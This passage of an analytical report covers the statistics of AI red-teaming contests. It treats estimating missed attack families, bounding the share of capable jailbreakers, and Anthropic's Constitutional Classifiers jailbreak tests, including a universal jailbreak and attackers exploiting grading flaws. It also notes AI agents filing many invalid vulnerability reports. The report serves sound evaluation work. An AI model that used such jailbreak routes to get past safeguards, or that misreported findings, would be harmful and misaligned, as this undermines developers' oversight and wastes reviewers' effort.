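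Crucible shows how much the unit of scoring matters. Its busiest user made 37,698 attempts, or 17.6% of the total, so the effective number of contributors, measured by attempts, was at most 32. But each user could solve at most 30 challenges, and users recorded about 3,230 solves in total, so no one could account for more than 1% of solves. Automation was involved in about 5% of user-challenge pairs and produced about 7% of solves. Automation can therefore coincide with extreme concentration in attempts and hardly any in solves.

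Access to automation may matter as much as automation itself. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account, says the contest's automated testing tool was a huge help to anyone willing to learn it. Such a tool helps the skilled few most. An AI agent that anyone can instruct in plain English might instead help weaker entrants catch up, at least on easy targets. On hard ones, the advantage could go to whoever can afford the most computing. Equal budgets would limit that advantage, and results in Security Arena, where the organisers ran every attack program themselves, seem to have been fairly even.

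The best comparison with human experts comes from ordinary computer security. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions that used different models. One came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the other came seventh. The models are from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

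The ten people found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two of them spotted. Both versions of the ARTEMIS agent broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers wouldn't load its page. But eight of the ten people found a serious weakness that both versions missed because it required a graphical interface. In a contest, a mix of people and agents would probably cover more than either group alone. A hundred copies of the same agent might add little, since they could share the same blind spots.

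### Floods of worthless reports

The agents also made false claims far more often. By the counts in the study's results table, 14 of the agents' 41 reports (34%) were invalid, compared with two of the 71 reports from people (3%). Organizers can easily check a few false reports, but an agent can produce thousands.

In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that Google's staff couldn't keep up. Google had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial issues, while also praising AI for making bug hunting more productive (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too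 many reports*).

Other companies have changed how they receive or check reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme after a similar flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The bounty platform HackenProof now processes 70% of submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of 2026 (CoinLab, 2026, *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports*).

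A red-teaming contest is better protected against a flood of automated entries than a software bounty, because a program can often check a break in seconds, while a person may need hours to reproduce a reported bug. Bots are still a danger where results are harder to check. If a bot submits 100,000 failed attacks to a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of them, about 1,000 will count as breaks, and the bot can appeal every rejection. An organiser who admits bots should therefore limit submissions and appeals, even if attempts are unlimited.

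### A ban, disclosure, a separate division or a fee

A ban on automated attackers keeps the contest a measure of human skill, but it is hard to enforce. When Mulla and colleagues asked two language models to identify automated sessions, one flagged 580 and the other 881. *The no-LLM policy* of LakeCTF, a hacking contest based at the Swiss university EPFL, bans all use of language models and says the organisers won't enforce the ban. They chose a total ban because everyone can understand it, and because a rule allowing only free models would stop working as those models improved. Trust may be enough in a community that plays mainly for fun, but it is a weak safeguard when thousands of dollars are at stake. A ban also undermines any claim that the contest shows a system is safe, since real attackers will use whatever tools they have.

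Asking entrants to disclose their use of AI is easier and gives the organiser useful data. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a hacking contest in late 2025, let entrants use AI agents and required anyone who wanted a prize to complete a survey before the event, with the aim of measuring how much AI helped. A survey at the start can't show which breaks involved an agent, so it would be better to ask with each submission. Entrants will answer honestly only if the answer doesn't affect their winnings.

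Separate divisions are the best choice for comparing people with machines. The organiser can run the automated attackers on equal budgets, as Security Arena did, and keep a separate leaderboard for people. People who combine manual work with automation are difficult to place. On Crucible, 54% of the user-challenge pairings that involved automation also included manual work. A simple rule is to put fully autonomous programs in one division and everyone else in the human division, where entrants disclose any AI help.

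A submission fee targets floods directly. No red-teaming contest appears to have tried one, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose an entrant pays a deposit d for each submission, loses it if the judge rejects the submission, and otherwise gets it back with a payment V. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above

d / (V + d)

If entrants earn $5 for each accepted submission and lose a 50-cent deposit for each rejected one, they break even when about 9% of their submissions are accepted. Entrants in the injection contest had 12.8% accepted, so the average entrant would have made money. A bot with a 1% acceptance rate would lose about 45 cents per submission.

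But the same deposit would drive honest entrants away from the most robust models. If about 2% of submissions against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, as the earlier assumptions imply, the payment for each successful break would have to be at least $24.50 for entrants to recover their lost 50-cent deposits on average. Entrants would also lose deposits when the judge wrongly rejected a break, so those who appeal successfully should get a refund.

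Capping each entrant at, say, 20 rejected submissions a day would limit floods without charging anyone. The cap works only if nobody can open a second account, so the organiser would have to check identities at registration, not just when paying out prizes.

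## Estimating what the contest missed

Kennedy and colleagues describe coverage as the apparent main goal of existing red-teaming, but a count of breaks hardly measures it. In the indirect prompt injection contest, breaks rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, yet entrants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 of its 37 behaviours. An attacker who keeps breaking a model on the same few behaviours steadily raises the count without increasing coverage.

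Bad luck explains only some of those 24 gaps. If entrants had spread their 12,000 attempts on Opus evenly across the behaviours, and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have failed on only about seven behaviours. The other gaps must come from differences in difficulty, uneven attention or both.

Plotting the number of different cells broken against the number of attempts is more informative. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) draws discovery curves of this kind for automated attacks, showing the share of harmful goals an attacker has reached after each new strategy. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes *union coverage*, the share of a fixed list of prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. The equivalent figure for Opus, counting all entrants together, is 35%.

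That figure doesn't show how many of the other 24 behaviours someone could have broken, but reruns can help. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the contest's breaks on every model, and 2.5% of them, or about 67, worked on Opus. At most 44 of those had originally broken Opus, so more than 20 came from other models. If any of these worked on one of the 24 unbroken behaviours, the contest missed that cell.

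The organiser can list every cell, but nobody has a full list of attack families, so the organiser has to estimate how many the contest missed.

### Counting unseen species

Ecologists have the same problem when they net insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. The number of species they caught only once is a useful clue. If there are many, they probably missed many more, but if they caught every species dozens of times, they probably missed few.

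The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953, now known as the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next find is new = f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of species found exactly once, and n is the total number of finds. Anne Chao later proposed an estimate of how many species are missing, which also uses f₂, the number found exactly twice:

unseen species = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

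*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to machine learning, describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound.

In a contest, attack families take the place of species, and a find is one entrant discovering one family. An entrant who uses the same family a hundred times still makes only one find. Suppose a contest turns up 40 families in 150 finds. Eighteen of the families have one find each, six have two each, and the other 16 account for the remaining 120 finds.

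The Good-Turing estimate is 18/150, so the next find has about a 12% chance of being a new family. The organiser can expect one after about eight more finds. Chao's estimate is 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 unseen families, which brings the total to at least about 67. The contest has therefore found at most about 60% of the families.

The missing families make up 40% of the total, but only 12% of new finds would reveal one because each missing family is rare. If 27 families share a 12% chance, each has a chance of about 0.4% per find. Rare families can still be harmful, and neither estimate takes severity into account.

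Both estimates are also imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for Chao's estimate runs from about 48 to 127 families. For the 12%, a standard approximation gives a range of about 5% to 19%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any mix of common and rare species, but with 150 finds that bound is plus or minus 42 percentage points.

### What software testers learned

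*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimators to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs to find faults. It treated each path that an input can take through the software as a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on an image-processing library and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had come up exactly once and 70 exactly twice. Chao's estimator gave a total of about 6,370, so the fuzzer seemed to have found 77.6% of the paths. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

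The early estimate was about 18% higher than the later one, even though Chao's estimator is supposed to give a lower bound. It still led to the right decision at 12 hours, which was to continue. Böhme also stresses that the total covers only what the same fuzzer could find with unlimited time. An estimate from a contest likewise covers only what similar entrants could find under the same rules.

Böhme used a related formula to predict future discoveries. In the hypothetical contest, it predicts that another 150 finds would reveal about 13 of the 27 missing families. Ecologists normally advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size, so the organiser shouldn't use the formula to plan a contest ten times as large.

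Such predictions can fail when the search changes direction. After ten minutes, Böhme's fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements, and the formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer builds on its own successes. Entrants also build on success when one of them finds a template that works widely. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research that found existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in this kind of adaptive fuzzing.

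### Comparing two lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100 and finds marks on 20. The marked fish seem to be a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. In general:

total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists

Stephen Eick and colleagues applied this to software inspection in 1992, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. The method can work well. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted 140 faults in scientific data and had two very different checkers look for them, a rule-based program and an AI model. The program flagged 92 of the faulty items and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112 different items, so both had flagged 45 of the same ones. The formula gives 92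 × 65/45, or about 133, which is 5% below the true number.

The method can also fail badly without any warning. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count the actions of AI agents that were missing from incomplete logs. With two similar logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. When Theodoro added a record of a different kind, showing the final state of the system, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the same runs. (Theodoro had set aside 23 other runs because of problems with the data.)

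Similar logs omit the same things, so they overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Comparing two groups of attackers who learned their tricks on the same forum would probably give an underestimate too.

A weak second list can be just as misleading. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a case in which one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none. The basic formula then divides by zero, so the paper uses a corrected version, which gives an estimated total of exactly 12. That would mean the first reviewer found every defect, but the only evidence for this is the second reviewer's empty list.

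### Use in testing AI

No red-teaming contest appears to have published an estimate of this kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It adapts Good-Turing for a developer who tests an AI agent on a series of tasks and must decide when to stop. With 95% confidence, its bound holds at every point in testing, so the developer can check it as often as they like. An ordinary Good-Turing interval is valid only at a point fixed in advance. A contest organiser who monitors the ordinary interval and closes the contest as soon as it looks good enough will tend to stop when the result is too optimistic.

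Li and colleagues tried the method on 4,961 sessions with real coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. At the start of testing, a session had only about a 15% chance of showing a new category of failure. Even so, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance had fallen below 10%. A contest with 150 finds is much too small for this sort of guarantee.

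A contest also lacks the random sampling that the guarantee requires. Li and colleagues assume that test tasks come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way. Contest entrants choose their own attacks, and nobody knows how their choices compare with those of future criminals. The 12% in the hypothetical contest therefore applies only to the next find by a similar crowd.

### How a contest distorts the estimates

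Copying makes a contest look more complete than it is. When an entrant shares a rare method with a friend, two people find a family that only one would have found, and both estimates of what the contest missed fall. Prizes that draw everyone to the same cells have a similar effect, because entrants rediscover the same families there while other cells get little attention. Rewards for being different can make the contest seem to have missed more than it did, because entrants who deliberately avoid one another's methods find fewer of the same families.

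Unequal skill usually makes the estimate too low. A family that only experts can find may not turn up once among hundreds of ordinary entrants, so it adds nothing to f₁ or f₂. Theodoro simulated a similar problem by making the logs lose more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. With a fifth more loss on those actions, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before.

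The boundaries between families are the most arbitrary part of these estimates. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from another red-teaming challenge into seven broad families, one of which appeared in 51% of the dialogues. With groups that broad, every family may have been found by more than one person, which would make both estimates zero. If every text counted as its own family, almost every family would have only one finder, and the contest would seem to have missed most of them. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that in ecology, errors in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, which inflates the estimated population. An organiser who mistakes a reworded attack for a new family inflates the estimate of missed families in the same way.

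The table shows how much modest changes affect the hypothetical contest. In the second row, six entrants who each found a family alone share it with one friend. In the third, the organiser merges 12 of the single finds into six families with two finders each.

| Hypothetical record | Families found | Found once | Found twice | Chance that next find is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
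| Original | 40 | 18 | 6 | 12% | 67 |
| Six families copied once | 40 | 12 | 12 | 8% | 46 |
| Twelve single finds merged into six | 34 | 6 | 12 | 4% | 36 |
| Only the first finder recorded | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 820 |

The last row shows what happens if the organiser pays only the first finder of each family. Later finders have no reason to report, so every family appears to have exactly one finder and both estimates become meaningless. The Good-Turing estimate is 100%, however thorough the search was. Chao's formula would require dividing by zero, and the usual substitute, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, gives 780 unseen families. Software companies have the same problem, because their archives record that someone reported a bug but not how many people encountered it, so *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) had to test its estimate of undiscovered defects on invented data.

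Deleting duplicates does the same damage if they come from different people. The injection contest deleted identical texts, which did no harm when one entrant repeated a text but erased the second find if two entrants pasted the same published jailbreak.

First-break bounties are still a good way to improve coverage. Organisers who use them can pay later finders a small fixed sum, or run the automated judge on attempts that entrants never submitted. Duplicates can also stay in the record without distorting the scores. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts jailbreaks according to how many components they share, so jailbreaks with identical components count as one.

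### The five-user rule

Designers who test websites and apps estimate the share of problems that n independent testers will find as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is each tester's chance of noticing a given problem. The same formula gives an organiser's chance of recruiting a rare expert.

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen popularised the advice to test with five users, based on an average p of 31%. At that rate, the formula gives 84% of the problems found by five users, so a sixth seems hardly worth the cost.

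Because p is an average, the formula is too optimistic whenever problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the problems are obvious, with a 60% chance that each user notices them, and half are obscure, with a 2% chance. The average is 31%, but five users will find 99% of the obvious problems and only 10% of the obscure ones, or 54% of all problems.

Testers also differ in how many problems they find. In 2003 Laura Faulkner ran a usability test with 60 users and drew random groups of five from the results. Some groups found nearly all the problems, but one found only 55%.

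AI reviewers show the same gap between formula and practice. *Context Engineering* calculates that two independent tools, each with a 55% chance of catching a defect, would together catch about 80%, and concludes that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. Dong tested repeated readings by an AI model on faulty programs that had already passed a visible set of tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30%, while the formula predicts about 60%.

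Repeated readings by the same model aren't independent, and some faults were much harder to see than others. Dong's 20 readings by models from three families caught 48% of the faults but also flagged 36% of correct programs as faulty. Many of the faults that all of these models missed involved behaviour the written specification didn't define, so adding more readers can't easily fix the problem.

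Even a large contest can miss weaknesses that each entrant is unlikely to find. If each entrant has a 1% chance of finding a weakness, at least one of 464 entrants will find it 99% of the time. If the chance is 0.02%, that falls to 9%. An organiser who knows only the average chance can't tell how many weaknesses are that hard to find.

### Planted weaknesses

The most direct check is to plant some weaknesses and see how many the entrants find. For example, the organiser could leave a rule out of a model's instructions or switch off a filter for certain behaviours. Suppose entrants find 14 of 20 planted weaknesses. At that 70% rate, the 40 natural families found in the hypothetical contest suggest a total of about 57. With only 20 planted weaknesses, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

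The planted weaknesses have to resemble the real ones, which is hard when nobody has seen the missed ones. In another of Dong's tests, a program that traced reported numbers to their sources caught all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared everywhere. Someone who had planted only the first kind would have concluded that the program missed nothing. Organisers should therefore plant several kinds of weakness and report the results for each separately.

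The number of flaws planted can also affect the share found. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that one AI model found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one each, but only 39% in files that contained nine. People paid for each find may be less inclined to stop early, but automated entrants could well show a similar drop.

Old weaknesses may be more realistic than invented ones. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested AI agents on real software bugs whose fixes were known but hidden from the agents. A contest could similarly include an older version of a model whose weaknesses are on record, provided entrants can't look them up. In the benchmark, automatic checking could accept the wrong bug or reject something close to the right one, so the headline scores relied on matching by hand. Planted breaks should earn normal prizes, but the organiser must exclude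 them from the model's attack success rate.

### A held-back panel

An organiser can also estimate the total using a second group of attackers who take no part in the main contest and don't see its results. Suppose this panel finds 15 families in the hypothetical contest, nine of which are among the 40 the crowd found. The crowd then seems to have found 9/15, or 60%, of all the families, so the estimated total is 40 × 15/9, or about 67.

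The estimate matches Chao's exactly only because of the numbers chosen for the example. With only 15 finds from the panel, the crowd's true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%, so the panel should work long enough to find several dozen families, if that many exist.

Theodoro's results suggest choosing a panel whose methods differ as much as possible from the crowd's. Automated attackers or specialists from another field would be better than 20 more regulars from the same platform. The panel must also be skilled, because weak attackers mainly find the easy families that the crowd has already found. The same reviewers should sort both groups' breaks into families without knowing which group found each one.

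### Leaving out the top five

The easiest check is to remove the five entrants who found the most families and recalculate the estimates, which requires no new data. Suppose that in the hypothetical contest this leaves 27 families, including nine found once and five found twice. Chao's estimate is then about eight unseen families, for a total of 35. But the full contest found 40, so the estimate without the top five is lower than even the number already known. The estimate of 67 may also be too low, because the next contest could attract a sixth expert.

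The injection contest found five groups of universal attacks, four with a single author and one with nine. Counting each author as one find, four of the 13 finds are single, so the Good-Turing estimate is 31%. Chao's substitute formula estimates that six more groups remain undiscovered. These estimates are very rough because the numbers are tiny and the organisers grouped attacks by wording, but they indicate that more universal attacks probably exist.

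Without those four entrants, the contest would have found only one group of universal attacks. Several entrants would have found that group, so no group would have had just one finder, and both estimates would have been zero.

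## How many attackers and attempts a safety claim needs

The number of attackers in a contest often matters more to a safety claim than the number of attempts, because attempts by one person tend to succeed or fail together. A thousand attempts by one person can provide little more information than a handful. Developers who say that a system survived a contest usually quote the number of attempts because it is the largest number available.

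### A thousand attempts, divided two ways

Suppose 1% of attackers know a method that breaks a model on half their attempts, and nobody else succeeds. The organiser can run at most 1,000 attempts.

Suppose one attacker in a hundred knows a method that breaks the model on half of attempts, and nobody else can break it. If ten people make 100 attempts each, the chance that none of them knows the method is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, every attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The expected attack success rate is 0.5% in both contests, but the first would usually record no breaks, even though one attacker in a hundred could easily break the model.

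One attempt each works only because the method is so reliable. In LLMail-Inject, teams needed 506 submissions on average before they first beat the strongest single detector. If capable attackers succeed only once in 500 attempts, 1,000 people with one attempt each will almost certainly find nothing. When a share p of attackers is capable, each capable attempt succeeds with probability s, and n people make m attempts each, the chance of missing the weakness is

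[1 − p(1 − (1 − s)^m)]^n

The table applies this to both cases, with 1% of attackers capable.

| Hypothetical plan | Total attempts | Chance of missing a method that works half the time | Chance of missing one that works once in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 100 attempts each | 1,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 1,000 people, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | 0.7% | 98% |
| 10 people, 15,000 attempts each | 150,000 | 90% | 90% |
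| 300 people, 500 attempts each | 150,000 | 5% | 15% |
| 1,000 people, 150 attempts each | 150,000 | under 0.01% | 7% |

For a fixed total number of attempts, the formula always gives a better result with more people making fewer attempts each. But it assumes that attempts are independent, and real attackers learn as they go. If nobody could break a hard target in their first 200 attempts, the plan in the last row would find no breaks. An organiser therefore has to plan both the number of attackers and the attempts per person, and should base the attempts per person on how long successful attackers took on similar targets.

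About 350 people would have to make 1,000 attempts each to bring the chance of missing the harder weakness below 5%. That is 350,000 attempts, more than the indirect prompt injection contest logged across 13 models. If entrants in that contest spread their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 evenly across behaviours, each behaviour received about 324. Even if all 324 came from people with a method that works once in 500 attempts, there would be about a 50% chance that none succeeded. The fact that nobody broke Opus on 24 of the behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it resists them.

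### The rule of three

When nobody breaks a system, the organiser can still put an upper limit on the share of attackers who could have. If a share p could succeed, the chance that n randomly chosen attackers include none of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest share still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

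p ≈ 3 / n

If none of *n* attackers succeeds, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the share of people who could. This is the formula for the chance of including a rare expert, solved for the share instead of the number of people. The limit is 1% with 300 unsuccessful attackers and 10% with 30 (9.5% without the approximation).

The limit depends on whether n counts attempts or attackers. For the ten people who made 100 attempts each, the formula gives a limit of 0.3% if n is the 1,000 attempts and 30% if n is the ten attackers, though an exact calculation lowers the second figure to 26%. The 0.3% limit would be right only if each attempt came from a newly drawn attacker.

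The limit applies to people like the ones who took part. If 300 entrants include 20 experts, the result implies that at most 1% of a similar mix of people could succeed, but the limit for experts alone is about 14%. Criminals and intelligence services don't enter contests, so extending the limit to them requires an argument that they are no more capable than the entrants.

It also applies only to the effort those people made. An attacker who gave up after an hour shows only that they couldn't break the system in an hour. If a capable attacker has only a 50% chance of succeeding before the deadline, the limit on the share who are capable doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

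Even if at most 1% of attackers could succeed, up to 100 may find a way in when 10,000 similar people try after release. With a universal jailbreak, one successful attacker may be enough to let others in, because that person can post it online. If we start by treating every share of successful attackers from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 attackers fail, the chance that at least one of the next 300 succeeds is about 50%. That starting assumption is too pessimistic for a well-defended system, but the result shows that a clean record is weak evidence that many more attackers will all fail.

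### The design effect

If entrants do find breaks, the organiser will want to report an attack success rate with a margin of error. The usual formula treats every attempt as independent, which makes the margin too small. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

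design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same attacker. It is 0 if all attackers have the same chance of success, and 1 if each attacker either always succeeds or always fails.

Let attacker i make mᵢ attempts, let M be the total number of attempts, let v be the variance of a single attempt, and let r be the correlation between two attempts by the same attacker. If all attempts were independent, the number of breaks would have variance Mv. Each ordered pair of attempts by the same attacker adds rv to that variance, and attacker i has mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) such pairs. Dividing the new total by Mv gives the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m = Σmᵢ²/M.

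This m is the *size-weighted mean*, the average number of attempts made by the person behind a randomly chosen attempt. It equals the total number of attempts divided by the effective number of contributors. In the injection contest, the ordinary mean was 585 attempts per entrant, but the size-weighted mean was at least 4,200, because most attempts came from very active entrants.

In the hypothetical case at the start of this section, r is about 0.5. With ten people making 100 attempts each, the design effect is about 50, so their 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

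Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for tool-use scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Under the usual formula for a proportion, a margin of 0.14 points implies about 90,000 independent attempts. Their intervals for coding and computer use imply roughly another 120,000, so the three categories together account for most of the attempts in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues evidently calculated the intervals as if each attempt were independent.

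To adjust the margin, we can assume that tool-use attempts were as concentrated as attempts in the contest overall, where 50 people made 88% of them. This makes the size-weighted mean at least 1,400. Nobody has published r for this contest, so the table shows several values. If attempts by one person resemble each other only because attackers differ in skill, each r corresponds to a particular spread in attackers' true success rates.

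| Assumed r | Standard deviation of attackers' true success rates | Equivalent number of independent attempts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 90,000 | ±0.14 points |
| 0.001 | 0.7 points | 38,000 | ±0.22 points |
| 0.01 | 2.1 points | 6,000 | ±0.54 points |
| 0.05 | 4.8 points | 1,300 | ±1.2 points |

Even an r of 0.01 nearly quadruples the margin. At that r, a fairly good attacker succeeds about 7% of the time and a fairly poor one about 3%, which isn't an extreme difference. If each attacker kept rewording a single idea, r would be higher. The margins are minimums because they assume that the top 50 all made the same number of attempts.

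The correction changes some conclusions and leaves others alone. With the published intervals, the gap between computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%) is about six standard errors. With an r of 0.01, it is about two, which could just about be chance. The gap between tool use and coding is still almost seven standard errors. (These figures treat the attackers in each setting as separate groups. If the same people attacked in both, the gaps would be somewhat more certain, because an able attacker raises both rates.)

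### Resampling by attacker

An organiser with the contest's log doesn't need to assume a value for r. The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, and here it should draw attackers:

1. List everyone who made at least one attempt.
2. Draw the same number of names at random, putting each name back after drawing it, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
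3. Include all of a person's attempts every time their name comes up, and calculate the attack success rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the invented bookshop contest, entrants made 900 attempts on Heron and broke it 45 times. Ada made 100 of those attempts and found 40 of the breaks. The ordinary formula gives a break rate of 5%, plus or minus 1.4 points. When we resample attackers, Ada is missing from about 37% of the samples, where the rate is around 0.6%, and appears twice in about 18%, where it is around 8.5%. If many people made the other attempts and five different people found the other five breaks, the 95% range runs from roughly 0.3% to 12%. This range describes what the organiser knows about Heron much better, because the result depends on whether someone like Ada enters.

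To compare two models, the organiser should keep each person's attempts on both models together and calculate the difference in every sample, because many of the same people attacked both.

The bootstrap fails if nobody broke the model, because every sample then contains zero breaks and the range is 0% to 0%. The organiser has to use the rule of three instead. The bootstrap also tends to give ranges that are too narrow when there are only a few attackers, and it can't account for kinds of attacker who never entered.

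Dziemian and colleagues would like to rerun each attack. That would measure the randomness in the models' answers, but the organisers would still need to resample attackers to measure how much the result depends on who happened to take part.

Automated tests need the same care, because their prompts also come in groups. Anthropic tested an improved version of its Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% succeeded. It calculated its confidence intervals with the ordinary formula for independent trials, which gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. But the prompts recombined known techniques and targeted only ten forbidden questions. The margin may be right for more prompts of this kind, but it is a poor guide to new questions or techniques. Anthropic would have to resample by question and by technique to get a margin that accounts for those.

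### The invited test of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has had people attack these classifiers several times since 2024, and the results show how much a safety claim depends on who attacks and for how long. For the first test, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people to find one method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

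Participants submitted 113 reports. A question counted as answered if the answer had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful person answered six across all their reports.

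None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, at most 1.6% of similar people could have found one. Using all 405 invitees would lower that bound to 0.7%, but more than half of them hardly tried. Even 183 is a generous count of serious attackers, since someone could qualify as active in an afternoon.

Anthropic estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It counted the periods when each person used the system, then calibrated the result against participants' own reports of their hours. Anthropic warns that these reports may have inflated the estimate. A total of 4,720 hours would allow at most 157 people to work 30 hours each, and probably far fewer did.

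The system they attacked was also too strict to sell, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Its record therefore supports a claim about what such classifiers can achieve, but not about the safety of a product.

The test also exposed problems outside the classifiers. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a deployment flaw that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the output. It also concluded that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted.

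### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic does not specify which version in its account, but the focus on chemical weapons matches the improved classifiers, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. So the public attackers probably faced a different, more practical system than the invited group did.

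The 339 participants were only those who passed at least one of the demonstration's eight questions. They accounted for more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, in more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Anthropic chose the smaller group to focus on people with some experience of jailbreaking, which is reasonable, but it excludes skilled people who passed none of the questions. A rate calculated from the 339 will therefore be too high.

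One of the four winning entrants, a pair working together, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged that another entrant's method was borderline and that the other two had passed all eight levels without a universal jailbreak.

These results are compatible with those of the invited test, even though they look like a reversal. If one attacker in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will include no such attacker 58% of the time. If only one in 13,960 can, that rises to 99%. The invited group could easily have missed such a person even if both systems had been equally robust.

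Four participants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day. If Anthropic had planned a five-day event, it could have reported that nobody passed them all. It announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded existing ones to continue. A report on a contest should therefore include when the organiser set the closing date and the prizes, and whether either changed.

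Anthropic checked the automated grader afterwards and found that it had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. That rate is low, but with only four complete passes a single wrong verdict could matter, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

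### The 2026 successor

In 2026 Anthropic published results for four systems. Attackers had tried to break each one with eight forbidden questions. The last-generation system checks inputs and outputs separately, while the exchange classifier checks the output in the context of the input. The two-stage system screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The production system uses the protected model's internal activity for its first screening.

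Anthropic counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that got the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals in the table are calculated as if these finds were independent.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
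| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

One find in 198,000 queries is weak evidence for Anthropic's description of the production system as the most robust of the four, though it may well be. A system exactly as vulnerable as the last generation would produce one find or none in that many queries about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because finds depend on who is attacking, and the rate per query is the same whether 13 people found one vulnerability each or one person found 13. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty for the two-stage test.

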